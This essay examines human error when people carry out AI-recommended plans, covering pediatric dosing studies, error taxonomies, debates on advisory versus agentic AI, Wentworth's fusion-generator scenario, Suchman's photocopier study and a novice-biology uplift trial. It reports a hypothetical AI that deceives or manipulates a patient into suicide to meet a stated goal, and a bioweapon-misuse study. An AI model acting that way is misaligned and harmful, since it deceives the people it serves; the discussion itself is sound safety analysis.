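# Human error in carrying out plans recommended by AI

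## How a recommendation becomes an outcome

Human error in carrying out plans recommended by AI is whatever goes wrong on the human side between an AI system's recommendation and the result of acting on it. The problem is much older than AI, and children's medicine is an everyday example. A doctor sees a feverish child, recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen, and sends the family home with instructions. Samuels-Kalow, Tassone and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department*, telephoned parents two to three days after such a visit and asked what they had given. Before the hospital changed how its staff explained the medicines, 25 of 68 families had got the dose or timing wrong for a medicine they had used, even though any dose within 20% of the right one for the child's weight counted as safe. The number of families with an error rose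 to 44 when the researchers included what parents said they would give if needed. Doses that were too low were much more common than doses that were too high.

The choice of medicine was presumably fine. The problems came afterward, and the explanation may have caused some of them. The researchers note that discharge instructions tend to be brief and that staff seldom check whether a parent has understood them.

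An advisory AI system outputs recommendations or plans and leaves every action to a person, the operator, who may be a pilot, a patient, a clinician, an engineer or a shopkeeper. A chatbot that tells someone how to treat a burn is advisory. An AI agent acts for itself, for example by sending an email or running a command. Some writers think AI is safer when confined to advice, because a person then has to carry out the plan before it can have any effect. But a good plan can still fail if the operator makes a mistake in carrying it out, even when the adviser has no ill will. The advice itself may be sound, incomplete or mistaken.

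Execution is the operator's carrying out of a recommendation, from the first step to the last. Adherence is how often, or how fully, the operator does what the system recommended. An operator can adhere to a recommendation and still carry it out badly. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a review of trials, describes one in which 38% of caregivers given ordinary instructions for a daily medicine did not adhere to it, and 48% measured the dose wrongly. Whether advice helped depends on a comparison with baseline practice, which is what the operator would have done without the advice. For example, a parent who reads only part of a dosing sheet may still do better than one who guesses.

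### Five points at which the operator can fail

People who study accidents in nuclear plants have long broken human action into stages. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), list perceiving, interpreting, deciding and acting, and treat each as an opportunity for error. An operator who works from a machine's advice usually has a job before all of these, because the system has only the facts that someone gives it, and another job afterwards, which is to watch what happens. That makes five points:

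1. Informing the system. The parent asks about a dose and leaves out the child's weight, or the cold remedy the child took an hour ago.
2. Understanding the answer. The parent reads "5 ml" as "a spoonful".
3. Choosing and checking. A long answer may contain several options, only one of which fits. Verification belongs here: it is the operator's check, before acting, that a recommendation is right for the situation at hand.
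4. Carrying out the steps. The parent has the right dose in mind and draws up the wrong one.
5. Noticing that something has gone wrong, while there is still time to put it right.

Noticing differs from the other four because it can allow a person to correct a failure at any of them. How well it works seems to depend on how quickly and clearly people see the results of their actions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar computer games. Over 144 game runs, the researchers confirmed 136 cases in which a player's input differed from what the player had meant to do, and the players corrected 134 of them. Players corrected wrong beliefs about the rules somewhat less often, in 11 of 15 cases, though 15 is a small sample.

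In a game, a player sees the result of a wrong move at once. A parent who gives too little paracetamol sees only that the fever has not come down some hours later, which could have several causes. The parent may then blame the medicine instead of the dose. One nurse told Samuels-Kalow and colleagues that parents sometimes underdose and then bring the child back because the medicine "[is] not working".

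### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary for such errors comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. He sorts them by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A slip or a lapse is an action that did not go as the person planned. A mistake is an action that went as planned but missed its goal because the plan was inadequate. Violations are a separate category because the person departs from the rule on purpose.

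Suppose the advice is to give a child 5 ml of a medicine every six hours for two days. A parent who means to draw up 5 ml but draws up 6 ml has made a slip. Forgetting the evening dose is a lapse. A parent who runs out, buys a more concentrated version and keeps giving 5 ml, believing that the volume is what counts, has made a mistake. A parent who knows a dose is due at three in the morning but lets the child sleep has committed a violation, though a well-meant one, as most are.

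Classifying a failure matters because different types have different remedies. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that slips and lapses happen to skilled people doing familiar tasks, and that training cannot eliminate them but better design can make them rarer. For mistakes, it recommends training and good procedures. Its suggestions for violations include checking whether the rule is workable and explaining why it exists. HSE also warns that some errors do not fit a single category. A parent who measures medicine with a kitchen teaspoon may have misunderstood the instruction or may just have picked up the wrong spoon.

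Good design can greatly reduce errors in carrying out a recommendation. *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting*, a systematic review, reports a comparison in which every carer given a syringe with a line at the correct dose measured accurately, against 37% of those given only a prescription and a spoken explanation. The carers with the marked syringe were probably not just more careful people. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argues that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved, so it is worth looking for causes in the circumstances and not only in the person.

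Leaving out a step is the most common error, according to Reason's chapter, and his explanation applies to anyone following a plan. The omission can begin when the person makes the plan, holds it in memory, carries it out, or reviews the work. The size of an error does not predict the size of the damage. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* describes a chemist who transposed figures while calculating quantities for two similar reactions. One reaction ran with 70% of the base it needed, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. The site had no system for checking the calculation.

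This scheme does not quite fit advice from a machine. In Reason's examples, the person who makes a mistake has usually drawn up the faulty plan too. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation exactly also makes a mistake in his sense, since the action went as intended and the intention was wrong, but the operator did not draw up the plan. Mistakes are the hardest errors to spot. Reason writes, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that even after someone detects one, people may disagree about whether it was a mistake.

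### Whether the advice deserved following

An operator can slip or break a rule whether the advice was good or bad. Three situations need to be distinguished, because pushing operators to follow advice more closely has a different effect in each.

Sometimes the advice is sound and the operator executes it badly, as with the mismeasured paracetamol. Closer adherence and better tools both help.

Sometimes advice is sound in general but the operator lacks the means to follow it. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had provided harnesses but nowhere to attach them. HSE classes this as a situational violation, which seems harsh because he could not have used a harness effectively. Similar problems occur in medicine. *Assessment of the Availability and Accuracy of Dosing Devices* cites earlier work in Ghana by Bayor and colleagues, who found no measuring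 device in the package for 46% of conventional oral liquid medicines and 97% of herbal ones. "Give 5 ml" is correct advice that many of those households could not follow accurately. It is arguably bad advice for them, since an adviser who knew what they had at home would have worded it differently. An AI system has that information only if the operator provides it, so this kind of failure often starts with what the operator tells the system.

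In the remaining situation, the advice is wrong but looks sound, and the operator carries it out faithfully. Following the advice more closely then does harm, and only checking it or noticing the problem early can help. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers on their own experiment, shows how weak such checking can be. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient, sometimes with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was. Compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from non-emergencies when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Wrong predictions worsened their judgement even on cases that they handled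 easily on their own but the algorithm struggled with. They did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. Most participants were students, and all were rating old records rather than treating patients, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to other settings.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Fluent text may make it worse. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small and specialised group from one institution, relied heavily on surface cues such as an AI answer's length, formality and number of citations, which are weak evidence of whether the answer is true.

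Designers often keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve or perform an action before it takes effect. An advisory system always has a human in the loop because it only makes recommendations, but that person may not be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### The arithmetic of multi-step plans

Even quite reliable people fail to carry out many plans, because the chances of success at each point multiply. If an operator gets through each of the five points 90% of the time, and all five are necessary, the chance of getting through all of them is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

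The same calculation applies to the steps within execution. If a plan has $n$ steps, the operator gets each one wrong with probability $p$, and any single error ruins the plan, the plan succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. If a check catches four in five errors in time to fix them, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step and the probability of success rises to $0.998^{20}$, or about 96%. With that check, a 100-step plan succeeds about as often as a 20-step plan without it.

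These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the mechanism. The assumption that any error ruins the plan is often too harsh. In the trial reported in *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, 63 of 151 caregivers measured a dose wrongly, but only 11 were off by more than 10%. The 59% is also too low if operators who notice a failure can repair it. An operator who passes each of the other four points 90% of the time, and who catches and repairs nine in ten of the failures, gets a good result about 97% of the time. Which of the two percentages is closer to the truth depends almost entirely on whether the operator can see the failure.

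The 82% also assumes independence, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next. That is doubtful, because a tired parent is tired for every dose that night, and a parent who has misread the units will misread them each time. Still, this matters less for the 82% than one might expect. If the error rate is 1% at every step, the 20-step plan succeeds at least 80% of the time (when no two errors ever fall in the same attempt) and at most 99% (when all the errors fall in the same few attempts). Bunched errors make the plan more likely to succeed because one error is enough to make an attempt fail, and bunching leaves more attempts with no errors. The 1% itself is the weaker assumption, and HSE lists giving precise probabilities of human failure without documented assumptions or data among the common pitfalls of risk assessment.

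Dependence does its damage to the check. A check is useful only after an error, so what counts is how often it fails given that the operator has already failed once. Nuclear engineers have a standard formula for this from a 1983 handbook method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate in a single expression. If the second action would fail with probability $k$ on its own, then after a first failure it fails with probability

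$$d + (1-d)\,k$$

where $d$ is the degree of dependence: 0 for none, then 5%, about 14%, 50%, and 100% for complete dependence. A check that catches four errors in five has $k = 0.2$. Putting that through the formula for the 20-step plan gives the following.

| Dependence of the check on the error | Errors the check misses | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 96% |
| Low | 24% | 95% |
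| Moderate | 31% | 94% |
| High | 60% | 89% |
| Complete | 100% | 82% |

Nobody knows which row is right in general. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of $d$, which engineers have used unchanged for over four decades. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. These are probably too high for typical pairs, because every pair they list had at least one attempt in which both actions failed, and no pair had more than 16 attempts.

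A parent who misreads milligrams as millilitres on a dosing sheet will most likely make the same mistake when checking the dose, and a second parent who reads the same sheet may well make it too. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose from the child's weight is much less likely to repeat the error.

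## The case for AI that only advises, and the fusion generator objection

As a safety measure, some researchers would have powerful AI systems only give advice and leave any action to people. They have in mind systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they disagree about how such systems should work internally.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an Oracle AI, a system that can act only by answering questions. They start from the worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to shape the future and might have flawed goals. Making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting it to answering questions is a narrower problem, but they still find considerable difficulties.

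Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, argued for a simpler kind of AI, which he called tool AI. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of AI, for neglecting the idea. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

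Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action $A$ would maximise some quantity $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$. An agent then executes $A$. A tool instead presents a summary of the calculation, including what $A$ is, its likely intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well. He thought programmers could usually separate the two steps and leave out the execution. He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which he understood as an agent locked in a box. A tool in his sense has no goals and so no reason to trick anyone, although it may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

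Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would not choose actions at all. One part of it generates theories to explain the available data, and another part estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be true. Given a question $X$ and a proposed answer $Y$, it averages over all the theories $t$, with more weight on those that are simple and fit the data $D$ well:

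$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_t P(t \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, t)$$

In practice a neural network would approximate this sum. The system would keep no memory between questions and would pursue no goal. It could still give advice, for example by proposing experiments for people to perform that would help decide between theories. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some of the dangers of goal-directed AI could return if users ask for plans of action. A user who repeatedly asks the system what to do next, does it, and feeds the results back in has in effect built an agent.

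Any of these designs is safe only if the system leaves all action to a person, the operator can tell good plans from bad ones, and the operator carries out the good plans as intended. *Tools versus agents*, a short essay on Karnofsky's distinction, gives a case in which the operator's judgement is easy. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it proposes two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but anybody reading the two as suggestions would know to reject it.

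The claim that an advisory AI does not act is only roughly true, because its answers change what people do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that influences the election. One of their remedies is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, raised a more practical doubt on behalf of the Singularity Institute. Most software does not make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, because getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little. This is a reason to doubt that powerful AI will stay advisory for long, but it does not show that advisory AI would be unsafe.

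### A generator that works as advertised

The best-known objection to relying on the operator applies even if the system only gives advice. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. He builds the generator GPT-N designs, it works, and he puts the plans online. Soon the world has cheap, clean power.

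He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk. With the plans in wide use, people will eventually work this out, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

The system in this story only answers questions, and its answer is accurate as far as it goes. The operator also carries out the plan correctly, and the disaster depends on this, because if he had built the generator badly he would have had nothing worth sharing. His error was to misjudge the plan, which in Reason's terms is a mistake rather than a slip, since he did what he meant to do.

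Testing the generator did not help him, because he tested only whether it produced power. Noticing the problem afterwards would not help much either because, as Wentworth stresses, sharing information is irreversible. This undermines the idea of making AI safer by allowing it only actions that people can undo, since an answer can be one of the hardest things to take back.

He concludes that people do not fully understand their own wants and cannot work through all the consequences of a large change. With a table saw that is usually fine, because the danger is obvious. But powerful AI is valuable mainly because it can handle problems too complicated for people, and those are the problems whose dangers people are least likely to recognise. So, he argues, either the system does nothing very impressive, or it has to help make its answers safe.

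Karnofsky's tool might have avoided the disaster, because it is supposed to describe a plan's likely effects along with the plan. But any description has to leave out most of the effects. For the generator, the tool would have to pick out misuse by strangers from everything else that cheap power would change. Yudkowsky lists four parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody had yet specified: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining things to the user.

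Readers who commented on Wentworth's post raised several objections to the scenario. One argued that getting a design is not the main obstacle to building such weapons, since a builder would also need materials and an enormous amount of electricity, which might attract the authorities' attention. That may well be right about fusion, but the argument requires only that some useful design have a hidden danger.

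Another reader questioned whether a text predictor could design a reactor, but also explained why one that could might not mention the danger. Suppose 99% of the people who invent such a reactor see that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% miss the danger and publish. Given the opening words of an article on how to build a fusion reactor, a system that imitates human writing will continue as one of the 1% would. Developers now train chatbots well beyond imitation, and chatbots often add warnings that nobody requested. Wentworth's assumption that the system would not mention the danger is therefore weaker for chatbots than for a pure text predictor, at least where the danger is already well known.

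Another objection was that the scenario is about misuse, and that the remedy is to control who has access to the system. Gwern makes the related point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people can misuse even a safe oracle or tool. One reply in the comments under Wentworth's post is that restricting access is necessary, because the system can produce plans for garage warheads, but not sufficient. A small group of trusted users, trying to help the world, could ask for a generator, fail to ask about bombs and release the plans themselves. The scenario seems to me most useful for showing that well-meaning people could cause harm in this way.

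 The people who ask for the design and publish it can all be well-meaning, and the harm still follows.

### One check by the designer, or one by every user

Wentworth thinks designers should deal with such dangers because users inevitably make mistakes. He tells a story about a bomber whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear looked identical and sat side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident, until someone put a little rubber wheel on its lever.

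A commenter replied that the levers caused trouble because they were close together as well as alike, and that nobody knows how close a dangerous request to an AI is to a harmless one. The discussion then produced a better analogy, a cockpit with many levers, switches and dials. People learn that a certain combination extends the flaps, and they write it down. Nobody has noticed that the same combination also retracts the landing gear if another switch is in the wrong position and it is between four and five on a Thursday, so an operator can cause an accident by following instructions that have always worked.

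Wentworth also compares safety to rolling dice. A designer who handles a danger rolls once, at the start. If the designer leaves the danger to users, every use of the system is a roll, and some rolls will come out badly.

One reader thought this too strong, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents can stay small however long people use the system. For illustration, suppose people use a system 1,000 times a year and, at first, one use in 10,000 ends in disaster. If the risk stays the same, the chance of 50 years without a disaster is $0.9999^{50{,}000}$, which is less than 1%. If the risk per use falls by 10% every year, the chance of never having a disaster is about 37%, and if it halves every year, about 82%.

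If the risk per use falls by 10% a year, growth in use of about 11% a year cancels the fall. People also have to survive their accidents to learn from them, and they might not survive even one widely shared warhead design. The reader's argument is much more persuasive for errors that do limited damage, as most operator errors do.

### Getting the right question asked

The user could have asked for a generator that nobody can turn into a weapon, but only if he had thought of weapons, and he might have needed to exclude many other dangers too. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, argue that nobody can list every caveat and exception to a request. In an example they borrow from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, because there is water in the cells of the eggplant. Experiments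 with medical chatbots have found that users also leave out facts they know.

Schneier and Raghavan write about AI agents, such as one that buys a coffee plantation for a user who wanted a cup of coffee. Confining a system to advice protects against that kind of misreading, since hardly anyone would act on a recommendation to buy a plantation, but it offers little protection when the answer looks like what the operator wanted. Schneier and Raghavan propose judging a system by whether it did what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. GPT-N arguably fails that test, because a conscientious engineer who knew that the generator could become a bomb would mention it unprompted.

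A broader question would be easier to think of. A reader asked Wentworth what would happen if the user asked GPT-N whether sharing the plans was a good idea. In his story this ought to work, because GPT-N can recognise the danger and the user needs only a habit of asking, not knowledge of physics. It would probably help real operators less, because a broad question about a powerful technology may produce a long list of possible misuses, and the operator then has to decide which are serious.

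Another option is to train the system to suggest the questions. Wentworth replied to the same reader that this fails for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. One is that the user may be unable to verify the answers. If the user asks whether the design could become a bomb, the system might say no and give reasons. As the reader had pointed out, asking the right question does not help a user who cannot evaluate those reasons.

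Wentworth also mentioned Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of spotting errors in a newspaper's coverage of a subject one knows and then trusting its coverage of everything else. An operator might similarly trust the system's choice of questions in fields where he could not recognise a bad one. Training also tends to produce whatever the trainers measure, so if they reward questions that sound useful, the system may learn to ask those and miss the one that matters.

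Yudkowsky had already argued in 2012 that humans cannot always verify an AI's recommendations. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a search tree containing billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, no human can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. These examples weaken the premise about judgement even when the operator has thought of the right question.

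It does not follow that asking is useless. People often rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot assess, and a track record can partly replace understanding. Suppose one design in ten hides a serious danger, and the system warns about 90% of the dangerous designs and wrongly about 5% of the safe ones. If it gives no warning, the chance that the design is dangerous falls from 10% to just over 1%:

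$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.012$$

The operator can benefit from this without understanding the reasons. But he needs good evidence for the 90% and the 5%, which is hard to get for rare disasters or new kinds of technology. He also needs the warning to be reasonably independent of the design, so that one misunderstanding of the physics does not make both wrong.

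Experiments can sometimes replace understanding too. A biologist who cannot follow the reasoning behind a protein design can make the protein and examine its shape. That works when a failed trial does little harm and someone knows what to test for. Wentworth's generator passed the only test anyone ran, but no one knew to check for anything else.

### Talking until the user understands

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested what he called consent-based helpfulness, in which the system would help only if it believed that the user wanted something and understood what it implied. In the generator case, it would keep talking to the user until he clearly understood the consequences for society and approved of them. This addresses the question that nobody thought to ask, because the system would have to raise it.

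Yudkowsky argues, however, that "make sure the user understands" is much harder to specify than it sounds. He retells an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is no cure and that the patient will inevitably die soon, having predicted that this answer will lead the patient to commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. In this example, the system's only criteria are that the patient's beliefs are accurate and the stated goal is met. If designers instead reward only good results, the system may give false explanations that lead people to do what it rates as good. Yudkowsky does not claim that any particular failure is certain.

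Long conversations also have a drawback. Schneier and Raghavan warn that a system could score perfectly on a test of misreadings by asking so many clarifying questions that it never does the job. And users can consent only for themselves. Someone might understand that his generator could become a bomb and publish the design anyway because he thinks cheap power is worth the risk, even though the people living near the first warhead had no say.

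### Having the system check its own answers

Bengio and colleagues propose something closer to the automatic check that Wentworth wants. A second copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that revealing an answer causes harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold, even if the user had not thought of the bomb. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and publishing the generator plans has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe under one and no chance under the other. Averaging gives 30%, which should be more than enough to block the plans, whereas a system that had settled on the more reassuring theory would have released them.

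The check leaves the operator with less to judge, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. A strict threshold would block the bomb, but it would also block the cheap power and perhaps many other useful designs that somebody could misuse. The operator also has to trust an estimate that he may be unable to verify. Bengio and colleagues do not think technical measures are enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

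None of these arguments gives much reason to believe or doubt that operators will carry out good plans as intended, yet a check on harm depends on whether they will. One commenter on Wentworth's post mentions a reactor that might leak radiation, or explode because the builder's materials were not pure enough. To estimate the harm from releasing that design, the second copy would have to predict how carefully people building it in their garages would follow the instructions.

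## Following a machine's instructions step by step: a photocopier, a repair task and a laboratory

It is hard to predict how carefully people will follow instructions, partly because an advisory system rarely observes them doing it. A driving instructor can see a learner reach for the wrong pedal, but a chatbot receives only what the user types and perhaps a photograph. If an operator gets a step wrong without realising it, the system receives no sign of the error and gives the next instruction as if the step had been done correctly.

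### A photocopier with an expert on its screen

Some of the earliest close observations of this problem come from Xerox. Its photocopiers had many functions, but some customers could use only three or four. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) describes how longer instructions threatened to overwhelm people. According to one story, someone proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead tried to build a machine that could explain how to use it.

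Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use such a copier for the first time with written instructions. Users complained that it was too complicated, which baffled the designers, but Suchman was as confused as the users. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a well-known book in 1987, reports a later study in which she videotaped first-time users of the same copier with an "expert help system" attached, a program that displayed instructions on a screen. Some users worked in pairs, which helped because people working together tend to say aloud what they think is going on.

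The program first asked about the originals and the copies the user wanted. It used the answers to determine a plan, then displayed the instructions one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensors registered that action, the program checked the final step of the plan, then worked backwards until it found the step that still needed doing. A user who repeated a job with the book already in place therefore did not have to reread the instructions for placing it.

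But the sensors registered very little. They could not detect what was printed on a page, or even whether a document was on the glass. Many instructions also included steps that no sensor could confirm. A user could get one of those steps wrong, do the last action listed on the screen correctly, and see the next screen appear as if everything had gone well.

In one session, two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The screen displayed an instruction to put all the pages in the document handler, a tray that feeds pages through automatically, but they put in only the first. Suchman found no sign that they had consulted the instruction, and thought they were probably relying on experience of older copiers that took one page at a time.

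| What the user did | What she meant by it | What the sensors registered | What the screen said next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put page one in the tray | Page one is ready to copy | Paper in the tray | Press Start |
| Pressed Start | Make four copies of page one | Start selected | Copies made, remove the originals |
| Took out page one | Page one is finished | Tray empty | Remove the copies |
| Put in page two | Page two is ready to copy | Paper in the tray | Remove the originals |

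After the copies came out, the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the screen. Anyone who knew the copier would have recognised her misunderstanding from that question. The screen showed only that the copies had been made, which was true and fitted what she believed. By the last row she thought she had already removed the original, so she was waiting for the copier to start on page two, but the program could not continue until the tray was empty.

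In Reason's terms this was a mistake, not a slip. It was hard to catch because putting one page in the tray was also a correct way to start a different job. Suchman accepts that a test for more than one page is easy to imagine, but does not think it would change the basic point. Such a test would also have interrupted everyone who had a one-page document.

### Reading approval into the next screen

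The users interpreted the copier's behaviour much as they would have interpreted a person's. They assumed that a new instruction meant they had done the last one correctly, and that if nothing happened they had not finished. These assumptions are sensible when a human instructor is watching, but they often misled people using the copier.

The clearest case involved copying from a book. The screen told users to slide a cover over the book, but several closed the whole lid assembly instead. That returned the copier to an earlier state, so the program again displayed the instruction to open the lid. One pair took this for a new instruction. One of them pointed out that she had not slid anything but had "just banged it down", but they carried on because the screen had changed.

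Another pair repeated the same loop and first decided that the copier was supposed to do the next part by itself. When nothing happened, they wondered whether the book was misplaced on the glass and the program was prompting them to move it. Detecting that would have required far better sensors than the copier had. Eventually one of them found the right cover.

A human instructor would probably have reworded the instruction. Suchman notes that people rarely repeat a direction word for word when the listener seems not to have understood. The program could only repeat the instruction, because the sensors registered the lid closing in the same way whatever the user had been trying to do.

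Because the program could not see what users were doing, they also sometimes thought something had gone wrong when it hadn't. Two users wanted five copies of a bound document, and the copier needed to make a loose master copy before it could make the five. An overview screen had explained this, but evidently they had not taken it in, so when they got one copy they thought they had made a mistake. The program detected no fault, so it displayed nothing to reassure them, and they started trying to fix a job that was going fine.

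One pair tried to deceive the sensors. They had already made their master copy, but the program kept telling them to make one, so they opened and closed the lid in the hope that the program would "think we're done". Suchman points out that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed the inner cover. An advisory system that infers a step from its traces, such as a lid opening and closing, can register the step as done when nobody has done it. This matters wherever operators have a reason to skip steps.

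These recordings are good evidence of how undetected errors arise, but not of how common they are. Suchman chose tasks she had seen new users struggle with, and she set out to describe the problems rather than count them. She also did not test whether people did better with the help system than with paper instructions.

### What a human instructor does differently

Unlike the copier, a modern chatbot might well have inferred from the user's question about the four copies that she was feeding in one page at a time. But she would have had to type the question, and she said it aloud to her partner instead. She had little reason to report it as a problem because she thought things were going well.

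Research that Suchman describes suggests that the ability to respond to the learner matters more than whether instructions are spoken or written. Julie Burke compared people teaching a novice to assemble a toy water pump. Face-to-face instructors gave brief descriptions and then watched to see whether they were enough. On the telephone, instructors listened for the novice to repeat or confirm each instruction. When they had no way to interact, they tended to give overelaborate descriptions, apparently to prevent every possible problem.

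Philip Cohen studied the same kind of task and found that experts on the telephone often asked the novice to identify a part before saying what to do with it, and often asked whether a step had worked. Experts who typed usually put the part and the action into one instruction, and checked separately only after a misunderstanding. A chatbot that gives ten steps in one reply checks even less. It could ask how many pages are in the tray before telling the user to press Start, but people would soon tire of such questions at every step.

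Even when an instruction is clear, the operator has to work out what it refers to. One screen told users to pull a latch and "lift up and to the left". A user struggled with the latch until she looked at the picture and realised that she had to lift the entire assembly. Suchman argues that all instructions are incomplete in this way, because they describe objects and actions in general terms and the reader has to match those descriptions to the things in front of her. More detail can make the matching easier, but the reader still has to do it.

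### Testing a faulty machine on a program's orders

A misread instruction does more damage when the system's later advice depends on the result. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who diagnosed faults in a device under the direction of an expert system. The program chose the tests and interpreted the results, while the technician mainly gathered data for it.

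This division of labour sometimes failed because an instruction was too vague to follow exactly, a technician performed a test incorrectly, or the program pursued the wrong line of diagnosis. Technicians who took an active part in the diagnosis did better than those who passively followed the program.

A test performed incorrectly still produces a result, which may look normal. Suppose a fault must be in either the motor or the power supply, and a test that always tells them apart when done correctly points to the motor. The program then rules out the power supply. If the technician connected the meter to the wrong terminals, every later instruction may concern a motor that works. Even if these errors are rare on any one test, they can spoil many diagnoses, because each test adds another chance of error, as each step does in any plan.

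An active technician might avoid this mistake. If he knows what a measurement is for, he may notice that the result is implausible and measure again. A passive technician would still replace the motor, even if he followed every instruction perfectly.

Telling technicians to be more active might not solve the problem. The active ones may have known more about the equipment to begin with, and a novice who second-guesses the program may only add errors. A better design might give the reason for each test along with the instruction, and show what a normal reading looks like.

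### A trial with 153 novices

The programs used in the photocopier and repair tasks could give only a narrow, fixed set of advice. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, can answer almost any question and reword the answer when someone does not understand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps people with little or no laboratory experience carry out difficult work by hand. They were concerned about misuse, since the tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

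The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without any AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked some answers, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

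Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either, although the language-model group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

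Other measures were more favourable to the language models. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that language models made success less likely, to 2.62.

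The same statistical model estimated the advantage on the core sequence at only 1.32, again with a wide interval. If the three tasks were independent, an advantage of 1.4 on each would multiply to nearly threefold on the whole sequence. The estimate was likely lower because the tasks were not independent. The same able people tend to succeed at several of them, and one very hard task can stop almost everyone, whatever help they had with the others.

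### What the null result can support

The main result is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the sequence. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%), so it would probably have missed an effect that most people would consider important.

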